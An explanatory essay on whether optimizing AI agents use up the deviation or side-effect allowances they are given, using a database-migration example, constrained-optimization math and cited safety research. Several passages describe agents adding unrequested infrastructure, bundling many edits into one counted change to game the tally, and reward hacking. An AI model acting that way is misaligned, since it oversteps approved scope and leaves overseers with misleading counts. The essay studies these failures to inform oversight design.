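# Do optimizing agents use up every allowance for deviation they are given?

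## Deviation allowances and the question of whether agents use them up

A deviation allowance limits how far an agent may stray from a plan that someone else has approved. No plan foresees everything, so the approver lets the agent make a certain number of changes that the plan does not mention. Beyond that number, the agent must stop or ask. The approver usually expects most of the allowance to go unused. But an optimizing agent, which searches for the actions that score highest on some measure, may have no reason to leave any of it unused.

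This problem arises in two areas of AI safety research. One is work on side effects, roughly the damage an agent does to things not mentioned in its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists side effects among five practical research problems and suggests, as one possible remedy, giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. The other area is a family of proposals that separate planning, approval and execution. In 2023, Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued for "open agencies", in which some AI models draft plans, others criticize the plans and help choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen steps under schedules and budgets. Part of his answer to the worry that AI systems will seek power is that bounded tasks come with limits on time and budget, so that answer depends heavily on what the agents do within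 those limits.

Working systems already look somewhat like this. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. A human sees one approval card listing the objective, the method, the sample wells the agent may touch and the number of injections it may use. Once the human approves it, the agent works without further sign-off, and software checks each submission against the approved terms.

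### Moving a firm's records

Suppose a firm wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. A manager approves a plan to export the tables, convert the fields, load them, and compare the totals. An AI agent is the *executor*, which means it carries out a plan that someone else has approved. The manager tells it that it may make up to 20 changes that aren't in the plan, but must stop and ask before making another. The executor knows the limit and can see how many changes it has left.

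Each unplanned change is a *deviation*, which can be a side effect or a departure from the approved plan, counted in some agreed unit. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. Her example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room, when it could have walked around it. In the migration, emptying a shared folder to make room for export files is a side effect if another disk had space. Converting a batch of dates that turn out to be in American order also departs from the plan, but the task requires it, so it is not a side effect. Each counts as one change. The executor can therefore use an allowance that the manager granted for necessary repairs on needless side effects, and the manager cannot tell from the count alone which happened.

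The *allowance* is the total deviation the executor may cause before it must stop or ask, which is 20 changes here. If the job ends after six changes, the remaining 14 are *unspent allowance*.

### Counting deviations and enforcing the limit

Counting deviations requires a baseline. Research on side effects often compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, though Krakovna noted on AXRP that "doing nothing" is much easier to define in a toy environment than in the real world. An approved plan is a more practical baseline. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, records what the agents did separately from the plan they proposed, so a reviewer can compare the two.

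*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) makes such a comparison exact, for agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. Let $W$ be the set of changes the agent successfully made, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ the changes the user authorized, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ a few bookkeeping changes that go along with them. The unauthorized changes are then

$$W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}),$$

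that is, everything the agent changed minus everything it had permission to change. Reading a file costs nothing, and neither does a failed attempt. In the migration, the size of this set could serve as the number of deviations. It is a measure of non-compliance, and it contains no estimate of harm.

Correcting the spelling of one customer's city and dropping every incomplete record could each count as one unplanned change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that dropping incomplete records can change the population an analysis describes; it may be a reasonable choice, but the user should get to judge it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, raise the same objection to counting in general. A canceled draft order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses behind, and a limit that treats them alike is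 either unsafe or too strict to use. They propose counting each action against the limit according to the loss likely to remain after every attempt at recovery. The example here keeps the plain count of 20, since most of the argument about using up an allowance does not depend on the unit.

The manager sets the allowance, but the executor should probably not track its own use of it, since it could split one large change into several small ones or describe a change as milder than it is. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, a trusted layer of software sits between the agent and the outside world. It deducts each action from the budget before the action takes effect, and it refuses or escalates any action that would exceed the budget. If a human approves the action, the system records it as a separate exception and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. Conditions other than a limit on the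 total can also require an agent to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent turns to a human when the cost exceeds what it may spend alone, when the action is irreversible, or when the chance of success looks too low. Under that rule, the executor might have to ask the manager about its third change if nobody could reverse it.

### Why the limit is not zero

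With an allowance of zero, the executor would stop and wait at its first batch of American dates. Such surprises are almost certain. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) argue that every agent works from an incomplete model of its surroundings, because designers cannot list every relevant detail in advance. They describe an earlier design that halts when it finds that side effects are unavoidable, which is of little use to someone who still wants the job done. Users may also accept some avoidable damage to save time. If a robot needs ten times as long to push a box around a rug as across it, its owner may well accept a dirty rug. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein write that designers who have defined low impact face the separate problem of making sure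 that the impact is not so low that the AI does no useful work.

Delegating a task also gives the agent discretion, whether or not anyone intends it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) observe in *Babysitting AI Agents* that instructions leave most of the "how" open. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reported failures in carrying out delegated work. Of these, 11.5% were departures from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, and another 7.5% were actions outside the scope of the task. Only 1.2% were complaints about agents asking for permission needlessly. People post about what annoys them, so the figures are a poor guide to how often each problem occurs, as the researchers themselves warn. The figures do show that unplanned changes are an ordinary complaint among people who use agents now.

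So the manager needs a number above zero, and has to choose it before knowing how many surprises there will be. A sensible manager who expects four or five will allow for a bad day and write down 20, and the problem arises from the gap between the two numbers.

### Two instructions that sound alike

The manager might say "do the task as well as possible within 20 changes", or "do the task with as few changes as possible". These instructions can lead an optimizer to behave quite differently, though in conversation they could pass for the same request. Amodei and colleagues give a similar pair when they describe what a designer should have asked an agent to do: complete its task within common-sense limits on changes to its surroundings, or complete it while keeping side effects as low as it can.

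Take four ways of doing the migration. All of them get every record across, and the numbers are invented.

| Option | Unplanned changes | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 h |
| B | 12 | 7 h |
| C | 20 | 6 h 50 min |
| D | 35 | 6 h |

If "as well as possible" means "as fast as possible", an executor given the limit of 20 chooses option C, which takes eight more changes than option B and saves ten minutes. An executor told to make as few changes as possible chooses option A.

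The limit of 20 is a *cap*, which forbids more than 20 deviations but doesn't penalize the agent for any number up to that. A *penalty* instead lowers a plan's score for each deviation, starting with the first; research on side effects calls these impact penalties. If a plan has score $V$ and $D$ deviations, the executor maximizes $V$ subject to $D \le 20$ under a cap, and $V - \lambda D$ under a penalty of $\lambda$ per deviation. If each unplanned change counts as ten extra minutes, option B totals 540 minutes, against 580 for A, 610 for C and 710 for D, so the executor picks B. At 20 minutes per change it picks A. At two minutes it picks option D, whose 35 changes exceed the cap but are allowed under a penalty alone.

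Both devices are used to train current agents, although they apply to computing resources and not to side effects. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven ways of rewarding an agent that has a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. One of them, Gate, is a cap, because an agent that succeeds within budget gets the full reward however much of the budget it used, and an agent that goes over gets nothing. Another, Linear-Cost, is a price, because the reward falls with each unit the agent uses, from the first action onward.

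Saisubramanian and colleagues use a method similar to the minimizing instruction. They first find the best score the agent could reach on its task, then let it fall short of that score by a fixed amount, called the slack, and have it minimize side effects within that limit. The fastest migration takes six hours. With one hour of slack the executor would choose option B, and with three hours it would choose option A. It may use all the slack in both cases, but the slack is extra time, and using it leaves the firm's data better off.

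Asking for the fewest changes has its own weakness, because it relies on a good definition of a finished task. An executor that minimizes its count of changes might leave garbled dates as they are, since each repair adds to the count. The article *low impact* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, warns that an AI told to paint all cars pink with the smallest possible footprint might obscure people's vision so that nobody notices the new color.

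### Three things "it will use it all" can mean

Someone who predicts that the executor will use all 20 changes could have any of three claims in mind.

The prediction may be that **full use is the executor's best plan**. Option C is a case of this. Every extra change up to the limit buys something by the executor's own measure, if only ten minutes in total. Amodei and colleagues explain why this is easy to bring about: an objective that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly treats the rest as worthless, so an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". A cap leaves that indifference in place for the first 20 changes and steps in only at the twenty-first. (How much the executor would gain from one more change is the limit's shadow price.)

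A weaker claim is that **the executor is indifferent and may use the whole allowance**. Suppose the score depends only on whether every record has arrived by Monday. Options A, B and C are then equally good, and the instruction gives no reason to prefer four changes to 20. The outcome depends on how the executor's search happens to break ties, or on habits left over from its training. Even a very small penalty per change would make A the best option.

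On the third reading, **the executor looks for reasons to use the allowance**. The job needs four repairs, but the executor also tidies customer names and adds a logging system, justifying each addition. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes agents that treat a narrow task as license to add infrastructure nobody requested. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) similarly describes "goal-reasonable actions the user never sanctioned". These agents exceeded a request, and it is not obvious whether a stated allowance would encourage or contain the habit.

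The same tendency can affect how an executor counts its changes. It might put 300 edits into one script and record the script as one change. The tally could then stay at five while the real deviation far exceeds what the manager had in mind. The *low impact* article says that an agent has an incentive to find loopholes in a bad measure of impact if a good one would hamper it.

Raising the allowance from 20 to 40 while keeping the job the same could distinguish the claims. An executor for which more changes are simply better would move to option D, making 35 changes and leaving five unused. An indifferent executor might choose any permitted option. If the executor looks for reasons, the number of changes it makes should rise toward 40 even on jobs where the extra changes gain nothing.

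### When the limit is a safety margin

Some budgets can be used up without any problem. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that do AI research, gives each agent a compute budget and makes deciding how to use it part of the research problem. Unused compute there may just mean that the agent could have run more experiments.

The manager's allowance of 20 changes, by contrast, is meant for bad days, and the manager may have accepted it only because most days would need four. Suppose each unplanned change has a 1% chance of breaking something that nobody notices, independently of the others. The risk per migration is then about 4% with four changes and about 18% with 20. Over a hundred migrations, an agent that always made 20 changes would leave reviewers with 2,000 to read instead of the 400 the manager planned for. The 1% may also be too low if it comes from past repairs that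 people made out of necessity, because an optimizer selects changes for what they add to its score, and those changes may not be as harmless.

The manager also loses a warning sign. If most migrations use four changes, one that uses 17 suggests a bad plan or a misbehaving executor, but if they all use 20, the manager can't use the count to spot either problem. And an executor that has used 16 changes to go faster has only four left for real surprises, so it may have to stop with half the records moved.

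The manager's response should depend on which claim is true. If using the full allowance is the executor's best plan, the manager should expect 20 changes in every migration and set a limit that would be acceptable every time. If the executor is indifferent to the number of changes, a sentence asking it to prefer fewer may be enough. An executor that looks for reasons to deviate is harder to manage, because it may also give reasons why each change was necessary, and the manager then has to check those reasons as well as the number of changes.

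## When the best plan spends the whole allowance

An executor's best plan uses the whole allowance if one more change would still improve its score when the allowance runs out, and stops earlier otherwise. This is a standard result in constrained optimization. Stopping short of the allowance is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the executor may have stopped only because further changes wouldn't improve its score.

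### The value of one more change

Let $x$ be the number of unplanned changes and $B(x)$ what the executor gains from them by its own measure, such as minutes saved. With an allowance of $b$, its problem is to

$$\text{maximize } B(x) \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le x \le b.$$

For now, let $x$ take any value, including fractions, and suppose each further change adds less than the one before. The slope $B'(x)$ is the marginal gain, roughly what one more change would add. If the slope is still positive at $b$, the executor should go to $b$, because any plan that stops earlier leaves out a change that would have helped. If the slope reaches zero before $b$, the executor should stop there.

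A *Lagrange multiplier* combines these two cases. It is a number $\mu \ge 0$ that stands for the value of a unit of allowance, and the executor chooses $x$ to maximize

$$B(x) + \mu\,(b - x),$$

as though it could sell each unused unit for $\mu$. A best plan $x^*$ that makes at least some changes satisfies

$$B'(x^*) = \mu, \qquad x^* \le b, \qquad \mu\,(b - x^*) = 0.$$

The last condition is called *complementary slackness*. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either $b - x^* = 0$ and the executor has used its whole allowance, or $\mu = 0$ and it would gain nothing from another unit. Both hold if the gains run out exactly at the limit. When $\mu$ is positive, the limit is *binding*, meaning the executor would exceed it if the manager lifted it. The multiplier $\mu$ is the limit's *shadow price*, the gain from one more unit of allowance.

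In a larger migration than the one above, $x$ unplanned changes save $60x - x^2$ minutes. The slope is $60 - 2x$, so the first change saves about an hour and the thirtieth saves almost nothing. In a smaller migration, the saving is $30x - x^2$, which peaks at 15 changes.

| Minutes saved | Cap | Changes made | Unspent | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60x - x^2$ | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 min |
| $60x - x^2$ | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
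| $30x - x^2$ | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

With a cap of 20, the executor on the larger job makes all 20 changes and saves 800 minutes. The marginal saving at that point is 20 minutes per change, though one whole extra change would save 19 because the marginal saving keeps falling. With a cap of 40, it makes 30 changes and saves 900 minutes, because making all 40 would save only 800, the same as making 20.

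The executor optimizes equally hard in all three rows, so whether it uses up the allowance depends on the job and the cap. The count alone is also a poor guide to how much the executor would gain from another change. A manager who sees 20 changes out of 20 cannot tell whether the next one would have saved 20 minutes or 10 seconds.

### Stopping too late without reaching the cap

The executor's measure doesn't count the time other people spend on its changes. Suppose they spend eight minutes on each one, because a reviewer has to read it or a colleague has to work out why a field has a new name. The overall gain is then $B(x) - 8x$, which is greatest where $B'(x) = 8$. On the smaller job, that means $30 - 2x = 8$, or 11 changes.

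The executor makes 15 changes. Together, changes 12 to 15 save 16 minutes but take up 32 minutes of other people's time. The manager sees five changes left over and may well conclude that the executor has been careful, although its last four changes did more harm than good.

On the larger job with a cap of 20, the manager could make the opposite mistake. The best number of changes there is 26, so all 20 were worth making and the cap was too tight. An executor keeps making changes until its own marginal gain is zero or it hits the cap, and neither stopping point depends much on where further changes stop being worthwhile overall.

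The overrun is larger when the gains tail off more slowly. In both jobs the slope falls by two minutes with each change, so it takes four changes to fall from eight minutes to zero. If it fell by half a minute each time, the executor would make 16 changes too many. I therefore expect the most waste on jobs with a long tail of tiny improvements.

A cap of 11 would suit the smaller job exactly but forgo 225 minutes of overall gain on the larger one, and the manager has to set the cap before knowing which kind of job it is. A penalty of eight minutes per change would lead the executor to the right number in both, if the manager knew to set it at eight. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same difficulty for general-purpose AI. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper argues that some limit on optimization is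 necessary because nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization turns harmful.

### Lumps and ties

Real changes often come in bundles. Suppose three tables each need seven changes to convert to a faster method, and a half-converted table is useless. Under a cap of 20, the executor converts two tables and has six changes left. One more unit of allowance would let it convert the third, so that unit is valuable even though six are unused. Complementary slackness fails here because it assumes the executor can use allowance in small amounts. But if the job also offers single changes that save two minutes each, the executor will use the six remaining units on those.

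If only the Monday deadline counts and four repairs are enough to meet it, the shadow price is zero and the executor is indifferent between making four changes and making 20. But there are many more ways to make a lot of changes than a few. Suppose 30 optional changes are available besides the four repairs, and none affects the score. About 760 million plans then fit under the cap of 20. Only one of them makes just the four necessary changes, and about 86% make 16 or more. An executor that picked among these plans at random would nearly always come close to using up its allowance. Real agents don't pick this way, and one that builds its plan step by step and stops when the task is done may add nothing, but the manager can't rely on indifference alone to limit the number of changes.

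### A buffer below a hard cap

So far the executor has known exactly how much of the allowance each plan would use. Suppose instead that on the larger job it must choose its optional, time-saving changes before it learns how many repairs the data need, which is equally likely to be any number from zero to four. If the total would exceed 20, the executor has to stop and wait for the manager, which counts as $K$ minutes against its own score.

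With 20 optional changes it will have to stop four times out of five, and with 16 it never will. Each change it gives up on the way down from 20 to 16 loses it between 21 and 27 minutes, and cuts the chance of a stop by a fifth. If a stop costs four hours, that cut is worth 48 minutes, so the executor plans 16 changes and keeps a buffer of four. If a stop costs one hour, the cut is worth only 12 minutes and the executor plans all 20. For surprises that vary smoothly, with probability density $f$, an executor that keeps a buffer chooses $x$ so that

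$$B'(x) = K f(b - x).$$

The left side is the gain from one more optional change, and the right side is the added risk of a stop multiplied by the loss a stop would cause.

A buffer like this protects the executor's score, and the customer records benefit only by accident. It also depends on details that a manager might change for other reasons. Faster approvals lower $K$ and can remove the buffer. Letting the executor do the repairs first can also remove it, because reserved allowance becomes less valuable as fewer surprises remain, and after the repairs the executor can use whatever is left on optional changes without risk.

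The executor's $K$ may also be smaller than the manager's. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that faces no further consequences after the human disengages, even though a disruptive answer may keep harming the human. An executor in that position would ignore the later harm and keep too small a buffer.

### Spending on whatever is cheap to count

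When there are several kinds of change, the executor also has to decide how to divide the allowance among them. Let $x_i$ be the amount of kind $i$ and $d_i$ the number of units that each one uses up. For every kind that the executor uses in part, the best plan satisfies

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x_i} = \mu\, d_i.$$

This condition means that the last unit of allowance brings the same gain wherever the executor uses it. The condition doesn't include actual harm, so a harmful change looks attractive to the executor if it counts for little against the allowance.

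A tight cap can make the executor's choice worse. Suppose one table is full of messy records. Repairing them takes 12 changes and saves 60 minutes compared with the approved plan, while deleting them takes one change and saves 50. An executor with plenty of allowance repairs the records because that saves more time. But if the cap binds and each change could save 20 minutes elsewhere in the job, repairing the records gives up 240 minutes of other savings and deleting them gives up only 20, so the executor deletes them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose counting each action by the loss it is likely to leave behind, which would correct this to the extent that the estimates of loss are right.

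Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, observed something similar in a trained language model. Their agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. Its allowance was a KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the agent's probability distribution over actions departs from the original model's. An empty reply from the student scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With an allowance of 10 nats, the agent used almost all of it to move toward a conversation in which nobody said anything. The first few blank turns add a lot to the divergence, but after them the original model also gives more blank turns a high probability, so each further one adds very little. An automated judge rated the original model's teaching better about 85% of the time.

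The same condition applies to effort. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) study an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, some of which its evaluation does not measure. The agent gives the unmeasured aspects less weight than its designer would, so it puts too little effort into them. Wang and Huang acknowledge that economists have known this about human employees since Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's work in 1991.

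They add their own argument about tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs that might interact badly, and 20 tools make 190, so if evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, it covers a shrinking share of what can go wrong. This assumes that each interaction needs its own check. A log of every database change covers many interactions at once, though someone still has to work out which changes did harm.

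### Objectives that leave things out

An optimizing agent loses least by using up things that neither its objective nor the count includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to them. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a human wants more of every one. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited shared resource, which the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, suggests thinking of as money. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot an objective that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one, and the robot optimizes it as far as possible.

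Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective. That would increase its score, so it would not have finished optimizing. Complementary slackness gives the same answer. The resource has a positive shadow price, and the omitted attribute uses some of it without adding to the score, so the attribute's minimum is a binding limit.

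One of their examples is a system that recommends content. It affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the human values the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best the human can get is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system starts there, maximizes only revenue and engagement quality, and can push the other two down to zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality, and the total falls to 14.1.

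The loss can be far larger when the minimums are lower. The second theorem covers worlds in which changing the attributes far enough in any direction either exhausts the resource or pushes the human's utility below any given level. (Formally, for every level, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least that good is compact.) In such worlds, and only in them, every incomplete objective can drive the human's utility below any chosen level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall low enough. This happens mainly because of diminishing returns. The first trades may be worthwhile, but the robot keeps making them after they no longer are.

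Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must leave all omitted attributes unchanged. If its objective values the remaining attributes as the human does, every gain by its own measure is a real gain. This is an allowance of zero, but their model can also show what a small positive allowance would do. If the recommender may lower diversity and well-being by at most 2 in total, it uses the full 2, taking 1 from each, and raises revenue and engagement to about 5.83 each. The four attributes then total 19.7, so a fifth of the greatest possible reduction causes only about 6% of the greatest possible loss, because the first trades away from the best point do the human very little harm. The cap helps a good deal here even though the system uses all of it, but only if it covers the attributes that the designer forgot to put in the objective.

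### Objections and later results

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, whose published reviews of the paper raise several objections. One reviewer thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption of strict increase in every attribute, and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to real learning problems. Another doubted that holding omitted attributes constant is even desirable, since a robot would have to keep cutting back a growing tree if the tree's height weren't in its objective. A third objected that the model assumes an AI able to perform arbitrary tasks, which no system could do at the time. That objection is somewhat weaker now that the same agents handle email, databases and code.

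Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but doubts that the second identifies when optimization does harm. In his example, a person values $x + y$, but an agent maximizes only $x$, where $x$ and $y$ can't be negative and resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The agent ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. A person who started with 3 of each is worse off, because their total falls from 6 to 4.25, while a person who started with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is not enough by itself to predict harm. It also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although the same kind of overoptimization can happen with those functions. Neth adds that the first theorem describes only the long run. That matters for a capped executor, which may stop long before the omitted attributes reach their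 minimums.

An agent can produce a bad result even when its objective leaves nothing out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that care about every attribute the human cares about but trade them off at different rates than the human would. Such an agent ends at a point where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, and some of those points may be very bad for the human. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet its best plan gives up satisfaction entirely. The paper proves that objectives like this exist but does not address how likely training is to produce one.

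In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) think it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. They give their own conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective does catastrophic harm unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. The main version of their result makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and they relax it only partly.

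They also prove a more encouraging result. Even when the designer can convey very little, some combination of objective and constraint strength does better than an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or the designer's wishes. The constraint is a penalty for moving away from that uninformed agent's behavior. The proof doesn't show the designer how to find such a combination.

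## How an allowance is spent over many steps

So far the executor has chosen all its changes at once. In a real migration, opportunities to deviate turn up one at a time, and the executor has to decide on each before it knows what the later ones will be. Whether it uses the whole allowance then depends on the value of saving a unit for later, which changes as the job goes on.

### The value of keeping a unit

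A planner can handle this by treating the remaining allowance as part of its *state*, the information on which it bases its next action. "Half the tables loaded, 14 changes left" and "half the tables loaded, two changes left" are then different states, and they may call for different actions. Let $V_t(s,b)$ be the most the executor can still expect to gain from step $t$ onward when the job is in condition $s$ and $b$ units remain. If action $a$ gains $r(s,a)$ and uses $c(a)$ units, then

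$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a:\,c(a)\le b}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',\,b-c(a))\big] \Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the condition of the job at the next step. This is a Bellman equation, and a planner solves it backward from the last step. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, use an equation of this kind for agents that must stop when a budget runs out. Lamb and colleagues give language models the same information in words: after each turn, the agent reads its total budget and how much of it is left.

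Suppose a deviation uses one unit and gains $x$, and leave out $s$ for simplicity. The executor should deviate now if

$$x \ge V_{t+1}(b) - V_{t+1}(b-1).$$

The right side is the value of keeping the unit for later. It plays the same role as the shadow price in the one-shot problem, but it changes from step to step. Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, derive this rule for an employer who interviews $n$ candidates in turn, may hire up to $k$ of them, and must decide on each one immediately. The threshold depends only on how many candidates are still to come and how many hires are left. Past gains don't affect it, so an executor that is already well ahead of schedule has just as much reason to make the next change.

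Some allowances have *carry-over*, a rule that lets the executor use leftover units in a later task. Without carry-over, leftover units are worth nothing after the last step, so $V$ is zero however many remain. The threshold at the last step is therefore also zero, and any gain justifies a deviation.

### One unit, three steps

Suppose an executor has one unit of allowance and three steps. Each step offers one deviation, whose gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the executor sees the gain before deciding whether to deviate.

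At the third step the executor accepts any gain, so its threshold is 0 and it gains 5 on average. At the second step it should therefore accept only gains above 5. Half the time it is offered such a gain, which averages 7.5, and otherwise it waits for the third step. A unit still unused at the second step therefore brings an expected gain of 6.25, which is the threshold at the first step. The executor always uses the unit by the third step.

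*Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) traces this problem to Arthur Cayley, who used the same backward reasoning in the nineteenth century to solve a version with lottery tickets.

Suppose each deviation also does harm of 4 that the executor's score leaves out. Deviations at the first two steps always gain more than 4. The executor reaches the third and last step with its unit unused 31.25% of the time, and 40% of the gains there are below 4. So there is a 12.5% chance that it uses its unit there on a change that does more harm than good.

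An executor that counted the harm would use thresholds of about 6.7, 5.8 and 4, and would finish with its unit unused 15.5% of the time. Its average net gain would be 3.23, against 2.95 for the executor that ignores harm. Nearly all of that difference comes from the last step. The executor that ignores harm turns down a gain of 3 at the beginning and accepts the same gain at the end, so a reviewer who has time to check only some of the changes should probably start with the latest ones. (Organizations near the end of a financial year often behave similarly.)

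The problem shrinks if the job is longer and the allowance stays the same. With one unit and ten steps, the chance of using it on a gain below 4 falls to about 2.3%, because a better opportunity nearly always turns up first. It grows quickly if the allowance is larger and the job stays the same:

| Units for three steps | First threshold | Average gain | Changes gaining under 4 | Gain minus harm |
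|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 6.95 | 0.125 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 11.95 | 0.45 | 3.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 1.2 | 3 |

With three units, the executor has no reason to save any, so it accepts every change from the start. The third unit raises the executor's score by about 3 but causes harm of 4. The manager who expects four or five surprises and allows 20 changes may be in this position, since the executor has little reason to be selective when its allowance is large compared with the number of opportunities.

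The executor always uses its unit here because every step offers some gain. If half the steps offered nothing, it would finish with the unit unused about 22% of the time. In more than half of those cases, no step offered any gain. In the others, the executor turned down a modest gain and found nothing later. Neither outcome indicates concern about side effects.

Hiding the remaining allowance from the executor would probably not make it more careful. Arlotto and Gurvich compare hiring policies that respond to the remaining budget with policies that set the chance of accepting each kind of candidate in advance. The responsive policies can come within a constant of what an employer with perfect foresight would gain, however many candidates there are. The fixed policies generally fall short by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of candidates, because they tend to accept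 candidates too readily and use up the budget too soon.

### Limits on the average and limits on each task

A firm that runs hundreds of migrations might limit the average number of unplanned changes per migration instead of the number in each one. Chen and colleagues give a small decision problem that shows the difference between the two kinds of limit. An agent has a budget of 0.5 and two possible actions. One always uses 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5. The other uses either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and leads to a reward of 0.8.

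If the limit applies to the expected cost, the second action just meets it, so the agent always chooses that action and half of its tasks cost twice the limit. If the limit applies to each task, and a task that exceeds it ends with no reward, the second action earns only 0.4 on average, so the agent chooses the first.

In Chen and colleagues' second problem, the agent first takes an action of uncertain cost, then chooses between a free action worth 0.5 and one that costs 0.5 and is worth 1. (They set the first cost at 0 or 1, but a cost of 1 would already exceed the budget, so this example uses 0 or 0.5.) An agent that tracks its remaining budget takes the action worth 1 only when enough budget is left. It earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for an agent that ignores the remaining budget, whichever action that agent prefers.

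An average limit also makes full use of an allowance more likely, because an agent can mix plans to reach a limit that no single plan would meet exactly. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the best policy under limits on expected cost may have to choose at random. In the first migration example, a cap of 20 changes on each job rules out option D, which makes 35. Under an average limit of 20, the executor does best by choosing D in about 35% of jobs and option B, which makes 12 changes, in the rest. Its average time falls to 6 hours 39 minutes, and its average number of changes is exactly 20.

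Efroni and colleagues also distinguish two ways of adding up violations over $K$ tasks. If task $k$ uses $C_k$ and the limit is $b$, the two totals are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(C_k-b,\,0).$$

Only the first measure allows "error cancellations", where jobs under the limit offset jobs over it. Four jobs with 35, 35, 5 and 5 changes have a total violation of zero by the first measure and 30 by the second. The same problem can arise in training. If the limits for different tasks are pooled, Lamb and colleagues warn, an agent can exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying under the generous ones. They therefore treat each limit separately.

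A limit on the average in effect lets unused allowance carry over without a ceiling, so past restraint can make room for a very large deviation. Suppose ten migrations use four changes each and the limit is an average of 20. The executor may then make 180 changes in the eleventh and still meet the limit. This can be reasonable if only the sum matters, as with a bill for computing time. It is much less reasonable if the 180 changes all affect one customer's records. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) gives the example of a robot learning to walk. Its owner wants it undamaged on every attempt, and a limit that spans many attempts can't express that requirement.

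A limit on each task can also leave some allowance unused for a while. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that, with high probability, meets a limit on expected cost in every task while it is still learning. It uses pessimistic estimates of how each policy will do against the limit, and falls back on a policy known to be safe when those estimates are too uncertain. This keeps it well inside the limit at first, but the margin shrinks as the estimates improve, because the margin was there only to allow for uncertainty. A manager who tests a new executor for a week and sees that it leaves half its allowance unused should not assume that it will keep doing so.

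### Moving unused risk to where it helps

Engineers who plan vehicle routes sometimes aim to use an allowance in full. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, consider a racing car that must reach the finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time only at the corner, so a good driver takes most of the risk there and keeps well away on the straights, rather than keeping the same distance all the way round. Ono and Williams call this *risk allocation*.

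If $\delta_t$ is the risk allowed at step $t$ and $\delta$ is the limit for the whole trip, the planner keeps

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t \le \delta.$$

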